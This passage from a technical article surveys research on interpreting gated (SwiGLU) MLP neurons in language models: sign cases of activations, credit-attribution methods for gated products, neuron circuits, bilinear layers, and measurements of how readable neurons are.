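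The 2025 paper describes the same neuron with the signs reversed. Its output weights point away from "again", its input weights point towards it, and its extreme activations are 5.12 and −3.48. The two descriptions are equivalent because reversing both vectors flips the sign of every activation but leaves the neuron's contribution to the stream unchanged. The small activations before "again" are negative in the 2025 paper, but they still promote "again" because the output weights point away from it. The gate weights are the same in both versions, as is the cosine of −0.85 between input and output weights, which puts the neuron in the depletion class either way.

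That class describes the neuron's other cases better. When the two readings have opposite signs, as they do before "meanwhile", the neuron subtracts from "again". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that this keeps the model from predicting a similar but wrong adverb. When both readings are positive, the stream points away from "again" and the neuron pushes it back toward that word. They suspect that the stream sometimes points away by accident, because of superposition. Both explanations are guesses based on the weights and on example passages. Neither paper includes an ablation of the neuron, so nobody has measured how much the small activations change the model's predictions.

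### What trained models do with the dip

Before such examples, researchers often treated the negative side of smooth activation functions as unimportant. Gerstner and Schütze quote Gurnee and colleagues, who in 2023 called GELU "essentially the same activation as a ReLU". Gurnee and colleagues also wrote that they would welcome case studies of mechanisms that use the negative values. The "again" neuron is such a mechanism, and Gerstner and Schütze believe it is the first to show that negative values of Swish can play a crucial role. The word "crucial" is too strong, because the evidence is a single neuron that nobody had ablated.

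Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence from experiments on whole models in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*. They removed only the negative side of selected neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, choosing the neurons by the shape of their gate readings. They collected each neuron's readings over a body of text, rescaled them to mean 0 and variance 1, and measured their Wasserstein distance from a bell curve, which is the average distance the values would have to move to match it. Neurons with a large distance tend to give very different readings for similar inputs, and much of their departure from a bell curve lies below zero.

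The researchers then set every negative gate reading of these neurons to zero:

new gate reading = max(0, gate reading)

Swish of zero is zero, so the neuron adds nothing to the stream where its gate reading was negative. Its output is unchanged where the gate reading was positive.

Applying this change to the top 2% of neurons in each layer doubled the perplexity of Llama and Mistral, and applying it to the top 5% doubled Qwen's. Changing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had much less effect. When Kong and colleagues started instead with the neurons whose readings were closest to a bell curve, they had to change about 35% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen to match the damage from changing the top 1%.

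They used this matched condition to test whether the top 1% had a special role in grammar. The tests contain pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject, and the model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Only the change to the top 1% caused large drops in scores, and Qwen was less affected than the other two models. On eight tests of reasoning and comprehension, the pattern reversed in Llama, where the average error rose by about 11 percentage points in the matched condition and about 4 with the top 1%. The one exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where changing the top 1% had the larger effect.

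In Llama, the top 1% also made the model worse than the matched condition did at predicting determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles, but not nouns, main verbs, adjectives or adverbs.

A shallow dip in the gate function can separate inputs. The function maps a gate reading of −1.3 to −0.28 and a reading of −6 to about −0.015. With an input reading of 10, the activations are −2.8 and −0.15. A ReLU gate would output zero in both cases, losing the difference.

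Kong and colleagues show that trained models depend on the dip in at least some neurons, but not that a model needs the dip to learn grammar. A model trained with ReGLU from the start would presumably learn to represent the same distinctions elsewhere, much as models trained with a closed gate did about as well as SwiGLU models. The effect also doesn't require gating. The researchers saw similar structure below zero in Pythia, a family of ungated GELU models, and less of it in OPT, which uses ReLU. This suggests that the smooth activation function, whether Swish or GELU, is responsible.

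Kong and colleagues changed both negative-gate cases together, so their results don't separate activations with two negative readings from those with one. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, discusses the first group specifically. The researchers kept only the strongest activations at each token in the experts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model. Removing 92.2% of activations this way raised the loss by only 2.9%. They also describe restoring reasoning with "double-negative activations", presumably those in which both readings are negative. A rule based on size would remove many of these because the dip keeps them small. Average loss is also a poor measure of reasoning, since most tokens in ordinary text need little of it.

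Strong activations still matter more overall. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range. But sorting activations by sign isn't enough to recover the four cases. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) explains that Nick Cammarata of Goodfire counts each sign of a neuron's activation as a separate "pole". By this definition, the positive pole of the "again" neuron would contain both the readable activations before "again" and the larger ones with no clear pattern.

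### Tools for reading gated neurons

Several public tools for studying neurons already existed when Gerstner and Schütze built GLUScope. Neel Nanda's 2022 website Neuroscope lists the passages that activate each neuron most strongly in a range of models, but it has not been updated to include newer ones. LM Debugger, also from 2022, starts from a prediction and lists the neurons most active on it. OpenAI's Transformer Debugger, from 2024, relies less on the largest activations because it shows passages from several ranges of activation strength, but it focuses on GPT-2 small, which has no gates.

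Neuronpedia, a website launched in 2023, is now much larger than any of these, with more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and other data. Its 2026 description lists support for probes, features, custom vectors and concepts. According to Gerstner and Schütze, it isn't designed directly for exploring neurons. This follows the field's move from neurons to sparse autoencoder features, which left less demand for a gated version of Neuroscope.

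Getting the numbers was a smaller problem, because TransformerLens, a code library from 2022, lets researchers read a model's internal values as it runs. GLUScope uses the library and largely follows its labels for the gate reading, the input reading and their product, so the library seems to have exposed both readings already. Its standard version didn't support OLMo, so Gerstner and Schütze used a modified copy that a colleague had given them for the 2025 paper.

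None of the surveyed public tools displayed neurons in gated models, let alone sorted them by sign case. GLUScope appeared in February 2026, three years after Meta adopted SwiGLU for LLaMA. For each of the four sign cases, it counts occurrences and records the gate reading, the Swish value, the input reading and the final activation. It keeps the average and the 16 most extreme examples of each value in each case, up to 256 examples per neuron, or about 90 million for all of OLMo-7B.

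Collecting this data took about five days on one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics processor, though the researchers think more efficient code could reduce that time. For the 2025 paper, storing only the highest and lowest activations for all neurons took about 25 hours on a less powerful chip. Once the data exists, producing a page for one neuron takes 30 to 60 seconds. The computation needed for a single 7-billion-parameter model was therefore modest, and probably wasn't the main reason for the delay.

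Gerstner and Schütze also compared neurons across OLMo-7B and found that the more similar a neuron's input and output weights are, the less often its gate reading is positive. Neurons that add more of what they read are therefore more often on the negative side of Swish, where a list of top activations is least informative.

People still have to interpret GLUScope's pages, and four sets of examples per neuron take longer to read than one. The public site shows only a few selected neurons, all from one model. GLUScope also can't be applied directly to mixture-of-experts models, which include Kimi K3 and many other recent open models.

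## Tracing circuits through gated layers

A prediction usually depends on many neurons in several layers, so describing neurons one at a time doesn't explain it. Interpretability researchers use the term "circuit" for the parts of a network that produce one behaviour and the connections between them. To find a circuit quickly, they work backwards from the prediction, dividing the credit for it among the values that produced it. Gated layers complicate this because they multiply values together, and there is no obvious way to divide the credit for a product between its factors.

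### How a product doubles the credit

A common method of assigning credit multiplies each value by the gradient of the output with respect to that value. For a sum y = a + b, the credits are a and b, which add up to y. For a product y = a × b, the gradient with respect to each factor is the other factor, so a and b each get a credit of a × b, which is all of y.

The SwiGLU neuron in the earlier example has a gate reading of 2 (1.76 after Swish) and an input reading of 3, so its activation is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. Each factor gets a credit of 5.28, so the credits sum to 10.56, twice the activation.

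Each credit is correct on its own, because setting either factor to zero would remove the whole 5.28. The credits are too large when one earlier neuron feeds both factors. If both are proportional to that neuron's strength s, their product y grows with s², and the method gives the neuron a credit of 2y, although removing it would remove only y. The doubling repeats at every gated layer. A path through three of them gets eight times the correct credit, while a path that skips them along the residual stream gets the right amount, so the ranking of components can change.

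Swish adds a smaller error because it is curved. At a gate reading of 2 its slope is 1.09, so the method credits the reading with 2.18 instead of 1.76. This raises the total from 10.56 to 11.83, so the multiplication causes about 5.3 of the excess and Swish about 1.3. For gate readings below about −1.28, where the slope of Swish is negative, the credit has the wrong sign. At −2, Swish gives −0.24 but the credit is +0.18. GELU has the same problem, but ReLU doesn't, because it is a straight line on either side of zero.

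### Splitting the credit or fixing the gate

Layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods from 2015, replaces the gradient with a separate rule for each type of operation. The rules aim to keep the total credit the same from layer to layer. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived a rule for products of N factors:

credit for each factor = credit for the product / N

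One derivation uses Shapley values, a method for dividing a joint result fairly. Both factors start at zero and are switched on one at a time. The first adds nothing, because the other is still zero, and the second adds the full 5.28. Averaging over the two orders gives each factor 2.64.

The alternative is to treat the gate as a constant. This also gives the correct total, but it gives an earlier neuron no credit for opening the gate.

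| Method | Credit for the gate's value (1.76) | Credit for the input reading (3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 5.28 | 5.28 | 10.56 |
| Even split | 2.64 | 2.64 | 5.28 |
| Gate held fixed | 0 | 5.28 | 5.28 |

Attention had this problem before gated MLPs did, because it multiplies values by attention weights and both depend on the residual stream. Achtibat and colleagues therefore needed the rule for attention as well.

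They compared the two remedies in LLaMA 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model with gated experts. They began with a method that holds the attention weights, the gates and the router fixed, then replaced its rules with their own one at a time. For LLaMA 2, they removed input tokens in order of credit, once starting with the most important and once with the least important, and measured the area between the two resulting curves of the model's output. A larger area means the credits better match what the model relies on. For Mixtral, they counted how often the token with the most credit was part of the correct answer.

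| Rules | LLaMA 2, film reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything held fixed | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% |
| New rules for attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 70% |
| Even split at the gates as well | 2.50 | 10.93 | 78% |
| New rules for the router as well | – | – | 96% |

In LLaMA 2, splitting the credit evenly at the gates helped about as much as the new attention rules did. But the test measures credit for input tokens, so it doesn't establish that an even split is right for any particular neuron.

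The even split is exact when both factors drop to zero together, but not when they change slightly, a case the test doesn't cover. If both shrink by 1%, the product shrinks by about 2%, as the gradient predicts, but the even split predicts 1%.

### Relevance patching

Patching activations from one prompt into another, as Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did with Mamba, takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by a gradient. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation.

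For gates they use the even split, which takes one line of code:

product = ½ · product + ½ · (product, treated as a constant)

The value stays the same, but the gradient is halved. For Swish, σ(x) is treated as a constant. When x = 2, the credit is 0.88 × 2 = 1.76, which equals Swish's output, so the curve no longer causes an error.

They tested the method on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to name the person who receives an object. The table gives the correlation between estimated and actual effects of patching the MLP layers' outputs, where 1 is perfect.

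| Model | Gated? | Attribution patching | Relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | No | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Medium | No | 0.551 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 Large | No | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-70M | No | 0.507 | 0.967 |
| Pythia-410M | No | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Yes | 0.717 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B | Yes | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Gemma2-2B | Yes | 0.910 | 0.952 |

The best-known result, the jump from 0.006 to 0.956, comes from a model without gates. Ordinary gradients had an average correlation of 0.70 in the three gated models and 0.35 in the five ungated ones, so gates were probably not the main source of error. Neel Nanda, a co-author, had earlier traced failures in GPT-2 Small to normalisation and to the model's unusual first MLP layer.

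The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the even split either, because the researchers changed the rules for normalisation, activation functions and gates together. Correlation also ignores overall scale, so it would not reveal credits that were all twice as large as they should be. Both methods did poorly on Qwen2-7B. Its size is a likelier cause than its gates, because relevance patching worked well in the two smaller gated models, but the test included no other model of that size.

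### Neuron circuits in Llama and Gemma

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, applied relevance patching to individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which uses SwiGLU. They held the sigmoid inside Swish, the attention weights and the normalisation factors fixed, and split the credit for the gated product evenly between its two factors.

The researchers prove that the split is necessary to keep the total correct. With the sigmoid fixed, doubling the layer's input quadruples its output. For any function with this property, gradient times input gives twice the output, so halving it gives the correct total. They used the simplified layer only to calculate credit and tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

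The main task was subject–verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence types, the researchers built a circuit from the neurons with the most credit on 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 other pairs. They set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. They also ablated the circuit, which should remove the preference.

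About 200 neurons came close to a perfect score on both tests. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two.

Earlier work had suggested that neurons were poorly suited to such circuits. In Pythia-70M, about 100 sparse autoencoder features explained most of the behaviour on this task, while roughly 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier comparisons used the entries of the MLP layer's output vector instead of the neurons' activations. Many neurons contribute to each entry of that vector, and nothing in the architecture makes a single entry likely to have its own meaning. Switching to the activations made circuits in Llama about 100 times smaller.

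The rest of the improvement came from the attribution method. The researchers first used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between a baseline and the actual value. With enough points, this also avoids double counting, since it gives y instead of 2y in the s² example. But it needed ten backward passes, and the neuron circuits it found were still somewhat larger than circuits made of autoencoder features. Relevance patching needed only one backward pass and found neuron circuits about as small as the autoencoder ones. The autoencoders had dictionaries eight times as wide as their input vectors. Their circuits could also include the reconstruction error as a component, so the comparison didn't penalise them for imperfect reconstruction.

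Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters gave similar results. For the smaller model, an autoencoder with about 65,000 features did no better than one with 16,000. Gemma 2 uses GELU in its gates, so the finding doesn't depend on Swish.

The special rules seem to matter less for larger components. On a benchmark of circuits made from whole MLP layers and attention heads in Llama 3.1, relevance patching and a simple gradient method had the same average error, 0.08.

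Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with substantial credit for this example and picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful. These 23 fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. For five of the six groups, rescaling the group's activations changed the model's top answer. In most of 50 such questions, rescaling a single neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

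These circuits are small compared with the model but still hard to read. Keeping more than 80% of the verb preference took about 100,000 connections between neurons. A circuit can also show that a neuron mattered, but not whether its gate or its input reading picked up the relevant information, because the method always splits credit evenly between the two. The neuron descriptions distinguish positive from negative activations, but each group combines two of the four combinations of gate and input signs.

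Arora and colleagues suggest that gated layers may let a model store more features while using few neurons at a time, which would make gates an advantage for interpretability. They didn't compare models that differ only in the gate, so the suggestion remains untested.

### Autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder avoids the problem of the gate by reading activations after the multiplication. A transcoder avoids it by replacing the whole layer, and *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) describes this approach as circumventing MLPs entirely. In a simple transcoder, each feature reads the stream only once:

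fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Where a feature is active, its strength is a linear function of the stream, so tracing it back involves no product.

A transcoder that replaces a gated layer may match it only on inputs like those in the training text. Suppose a gated neuron computes x₁ × x₂, and x₁ and x₂ are always 0 or 1 in that text. The feature ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) then matches the product in all four cases. But if x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 0, the feature gives 2 and the product is 0. More features would reduce the error, but no finite number of them can match the product everywhere. An explanation based on a transcoder describes the transcoder's computation, which may differ from that of the original neurons.

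Autoencoders do work on gated models. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues trained them on Gemma-7B, which has gated layers, and on two ungated models. "Gated" in the title refers to the autoencoder, which computes whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is. Both computations use the same direction in the input, whereas a SwiGLU neuron uses two.

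The new autoencoder beat the standard kind in all three models, and in typical settings it needed about half as many active features for similar accuracy. Raters who judged 192 features from Gemma-7B and 150 from Pythia-2.8B found the two kinds about equally interpretable. A gated MLP therefore doesn't prevent researchers from finding interpretable features. To explain how a layer produces those features, some researchers changed the layer itself.

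### Analysing a layer from its weights

Without Swish, a gated neuron computes (g · x)(w · x), and the layer is bilinear. Its effect on any chosen output direction p is then a weighted sum of products of stream entries, which a single symmetric matrix Q describes completely:

effect on p = xᵀQx, where Q = Σᵢ (p · uᵢ) · ½(gᵢwᵢᵀ + wᵢgᵢᵀ)

A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors vₖ with real eigenvalues λₖ, so the same effect can be written as a sum of squares:

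xᵀQx = Σₖ λₖ (vₖ · x)²

Each term depends on one direction only, and the terms with the largest eigenvalues usually matter most.

Take the neuron from the double-checking example, with gate weights (1, 0) and input weights (0, 1). Without Swish, its activation is x₁x₂. Its matrix has zeros on the diagonal and ½ in the other two places. The eigenvalues are ½, for the direction (1, 1)/√2, and −½, for the direction (1, −1)/√2:

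x₁x₂ = ½ · ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½ · ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

For the input (3, 2), the terms are 6.25 and −0.25, which add up to 6. For (3, 0), they are 2.25 and −2.25, which cancel. The neuron therefore responds to the shared direction (1, 1), minus a correction for any difference between the two readings.

Swish breaks this analysis because it multiplies each neuron's matrix by σ(g · x), which changes with every input. Arora and colleagues simplify the layer by holding this factor fixed, but the result is bilinear for only one input at a time. The difficulty with signs remains without Swish, and the case with two negative readings becomes more prominent. With readings of −1 and −3, a bilinear neuron's activation is 3, compared with 0.81 for SwiGLU.

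### Bilinear models

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) first applied this decomposition to small image classifiers. For handwritten digits, the main eigenvectors looked like strokes or whole digits, and keeping only a handful of them preserved almost all of the accuracy. Models trained without noise had eigenvectors concentrated on a few pixels at the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting. Without running the classifier, the researchers used those patterns to design image changes that fooled it.

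They also retrained a bilinear network on a puzzle whose labels followed a hidden rule. The network had to answer "true" if a picture resembled either one particular image of a 1 or the negative of that image. The dominant eigenvector showed the image of the 1. Its response is squared, so the image and its negative both score high.

In a six-layer language model trained on children's stories, the researchers examined a feature that promotes positive words such as "good" after a negation and a negative context. Two eigenvalues stood out, 0.62 and −0.66, which are nearly equal and opposite, like the pair in the two-dimensional example. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their effects cancel, but adding "not" strongly activates the one with the positive eigenvalue. The combined output of the two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual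 strength. The researchers acknowledge that they cherry-picked this circuit.

A broader test covered many features in this model and in two larger models, with 12 and 16 layers. For most features, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 with the feature's strength wherever the feature was active.

The method needs meaningful output directions to start from. In the language models, these came from sparse autoencoders, so the analysis still depended on a dataset. An eigenvector is also not guaranteed to represent a single concept.

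Pearce and colleagues report that bilinear layers matched the loss of SwiGLU when trained for the same time and had marginally higher loss when trained on the same amount of data. Shazeer had also found only a small gap, but neither result shows how large the gap would be in today's largest models.

### Sparsely gated linear neurons

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, also removed the activation function but let very few neurons act at once. A gating network scores a large pool of neurons and picks eight in each of several parallel groups. Within a group, the output is:

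output = Σ sᵢ (wᵢ · x) uᵢ, summed over the eight selected neurons

Here sᵢ is the gating weight of neuron i. The largest models use less than 0.1% of their MLP parameters for any one token.

This layer was competitive with or better than SwiGLU, ordinary GELU layers and two mixture-of-experts designs at four compute budgets, with models of up to 4 billion parameters. The comparison held compute fixed but not memory, and the new layer stores many more parameters. The largest budget, 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, was also small for a language model.

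Adding an activation function to the selected neurons made a 1.2-billion-parameter model worse:

| Function added | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 18.19 |
| Swish | 20.64 |
| GELU | 20.84 |
| ReLU | 21.09 |

Schug concludes that selecting the top neurons makes the layer nonlinear enough. But in Shazeer's dense layers, Swish and GELU both improved on a plain product, so how much the activation function helps depends on the rest of the layer.

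Once the gating weights are known, the layer is a linear map built from a few neurons, and researchers can compare two such maps by comparing their gating weights. Schug did this in a four-layer model trained on children's stories. The map for "dog" was similar to those for other animals, and the map for "Max" was similar to those for other names. The nearest matches for "wore" had no apparent connection. Swapping gating weights between prompts such as "The turtle was" affected which adjective the model predicted.

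This linearity depends on holding the gate fixed. The gating weights come from the same stream as the readings, so each selected neuron still multiplies two values that depend on x. Tracing credit back through both would bring back the double-counting problem.

### Which activation functions research models use

Much of this research still relies on ungated models. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested relevance patching on eight models, five of them ungated. Achtibat and colleagues measured token contributions in LLaMA 2 and Mixtral but studied individual neurons in Phi-1.5, whose GELU neurons are ungated. Rajamanoharan and colleagues included GELU-1L, a one-layer research model that uses GELU, in their experiments.

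There is little evidence that researchers chose these models to avoid gates. Rajamanoharan and colleagues picked GELU-1L because it allowed the closest comparison with Bricken and colleagues' one-layer ReLU model. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues traced their feature circuits in Pythia-70M, for which an earlier study had already trained autoencoders. The close comparison and the existing autoencoders are enough to explain the two choices.

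Pearce et al. and Schug chose their layers partly for interpretability. Both kept SwiGLU's multiplication but removed its activation function, the part that came from the search, because it prevents direct analysis of the weights.

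## Are SwiGLU models harder to interpret? The measurements

Many interpretability researchers turned away from single neurons around 2023, the year Meta adopted SwiGLU for LLaMA. The results that discouraged them came from models without gates, so SwiGLU can't have caused those results. In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic reported that most neurons in gated models are readable. The contrast with the earlier results doesn't show that gates made neurons clearer, because the models, the tools and the definition of "readable" had also changed by then.

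### Low scores in ungated models

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, which has ordinary GELU layers. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron, wrote a short explanation, and then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. OpenAI's post of the same title reports that just over 1,000 explanations, or about one neuron in 300, scored at least 0.8. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* puts the interpretable share at about 1.7% by the project's most generous measure.

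A low score doesn't prove that a neuron has no single role. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and stronger explainer models raised the average score. The explanations also described only the text that activates a neuron, not what the neuron does next. A neuron that activates on full stops might help the model predict a capital letter or count sentences, and this method can't distinguish the two.

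High scores were unreliable as well. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) put the same explanations through two stricter tests. The first checked whether a neuron activates on all text that refers to the stated concept and on nothing else. The second intervened on the neuron to test whether the model uses it to represent the concept. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

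Bricken and colleagues scored neurons by hand in their one-layer ReLU model. They divided each neuron's activations into 11 equal intervals, from zero to the maximum, and sampled passages from every interval. One of the researchers rated 412 intervals from 162 neurons and autoencoder features without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median score for an interval of an autoencoder feature was 12.

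The features serve as a control because the same rater found them readable using the same rubric, so the neurons' score of 0 can't simply be the result of an impossible standard. But this model had only 512 neurons to handle every kind of text, and neurons in large models may be under less pressure to combine roles.

### SoLU, an activation function designed for readability

A year earlier, researchers at Anthropic had tested directly whether an activation function can affect readability. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function of an ordinary transformer with SoLU:

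SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of inputs to all the neurons in a layer. The formula is closely related to Swish. For a single neuron's input x, the sigmoid in Swish equals eˣ / (eˣ + e⁰), which is a softmax over just x and 0. Swish therefore weighs each neuron's input against a fixed value of zero, while SoLU weighs it against the inputs to all the other neurons in the layer.

This competition penalises features that the model spreads across several neurons. In a layer of four neurons, SoLU shrinks the vector (4, 0, 0, 0) to about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), which is 95% of its original length. It shrinks the equally long vector (2, 2, 2, 2) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is 25% of its original length.

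SoLU alone made the models perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. With an added LayerNorm step, which rescales the layer's activations to a standard size, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary ones between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size.

Elhage and colleagues then compared SoLU models with ordinary ones at five sizes, from 1 to 64 layers. They drew 60 random neurons from each model and showed raters about 20 passages that strongly activated each one. The raters, who didn't know which model a neuron came from, spent one or two minutes on each neuron and marked it interpretable if a single rule covered at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons were marked interpretable.

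In the 64-layer models, the figures were 33% and 42%. The difference is about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise.

Even this carefully matched comparison made two changes, SoLU and an extra LayerNorm, and both contributed to the gain. A 16-layer model with the LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the other two.

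More worryingly, SoLU may have hidden part of the problem. It shrinks features that are spread across many neurons, but LayerNorm can enlarge them again when no single neuron dominates. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Among its weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. This check was informal and not blinded, but it fits the idea that the model still used spread-out features that someone looking only at strong activations would miss. Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about scores based on the strongest activations.

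Bills and colleagues also trained models with different activation functions, including one designed to make activations sparse, and OpenAI reports that this raised explanation scores. Both projects support the claim that activation functions affect how readable neurons appear, but neither result concerns gates.

### High scores in gated models

In 2024, Choi and colleagues published automated descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a SwiGLU model. They built on the method of Bills and colleagues by fine-tuning models to write and test the descriptions, and they kept the best of several attempts for each neuron. The descriptions still covered only what activates a neuron, and the one for the "John" neuron missed the name.

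Cammarata, who also started the project that produced the 1.7% figure, makes the boldest claim about gated models. Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Results were roughly similar across dense and mixture-of-experts models, including models as large as Kimi K3.

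The 90% is a share of poles, and each neuron has two, one positive and one negative. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could still be unrelated.

The estimate also depends on how many of a neuron's weaker activations a reader examines. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, but also responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata accepts that the percentage shifts with such choices and treats it as a rough guide. Tools can also make a neuron's jobs look less related than they are. An audit had flagged apparently unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron, but in many of those passages the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

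Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role grows by small steps during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. This explanation is plausible when researchers can watch the steps during training, but risky without such records, because a determined reader can connect almost any two topics through a few intermediate ones.

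Tigges and colleagues avoid some of this risk by testing whether descriptions make correct predictions. Research agents wrote descriptions for neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and another model used them in three ways:

- It judged whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- It predicted the neuron's activation token by token where activations were strong. Putting these predictions in place of the ablated neuron repaired 73% of the damage that such a method could repair at best.
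- It wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Even with the 95% score, most of the passages the judge flags may not activate the neuron. Suppose that a neuron fires in 1% of passages and that the judge is wrong 5% of the time, both on passages that activate the neuron and on those that don't. Out of 10,000 passages, the judge correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 495, so only 16% of the flagged passages activate the neuron. Random text is also easier to reject than text on a closely related topic. The 73% is more informative because it measures how much of the neuron's useful effect the description captures, though only for strong activations.

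Tigges and colleagues also define a neuron's role differently from earlier researchers, grouping its activations by the other parts of the network that drive it and use its output rather than by the topic of the text. Most neurons had one such group, or one that mattered far more than the others, but the researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons write to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This test is easier to pass than one requiring everything that activates a neuron to have a common theme. For example, the "John" neuron passes, although the prompts that activate it look unrelated.

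They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This makes it easier to compare neurons in different layers.

### Architecture and readability in an image network

Cammarata's most controlled evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that interpretability researchers have studied for years. They had found almost no readable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes developed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easily interpretable. The network remained broadly readable across a 300-fold range of sizes, though neurons in smaller versions represented more general concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

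If this result holds up, changes made purely for performance can make a network easier to interpret. That is a useful precedent for SwiGLU, which was also adopted for performance. But the result comes from several changes to an image network, and it doesn't show what a gate does in a language model. Cammarata also attributes part of the original network's bad reputation to weak interpretability tools.

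### How many neurons each token needs

The Goodfire result on sparsity, with its 2.9% rise in loss, came from a single model. inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each one had to keep per token. These are the results for the dense families:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
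| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models kept more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The largest model kept 286,000 neurons for a single token, and a person who spent one minute on each would need more than two working years to explain that token.

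These counts are consistent with the small circuits that Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1. A circuit of 200 neurons accounts for one narrow behaviour, such as choosing the right verb, while the 286,000 neurons preserve all of the model's predictions.

The Goodfire model looked sparser partly because of how the researchers counted. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but they left a shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. inneratom-ai found that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule when the shared expert was included. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12%.

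Mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends an expert only chemistry text, any neuron in that expert will seem to specialise in chemistry. inneratom-ai tested this in two such models by sorting tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't yet repeated the test on the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

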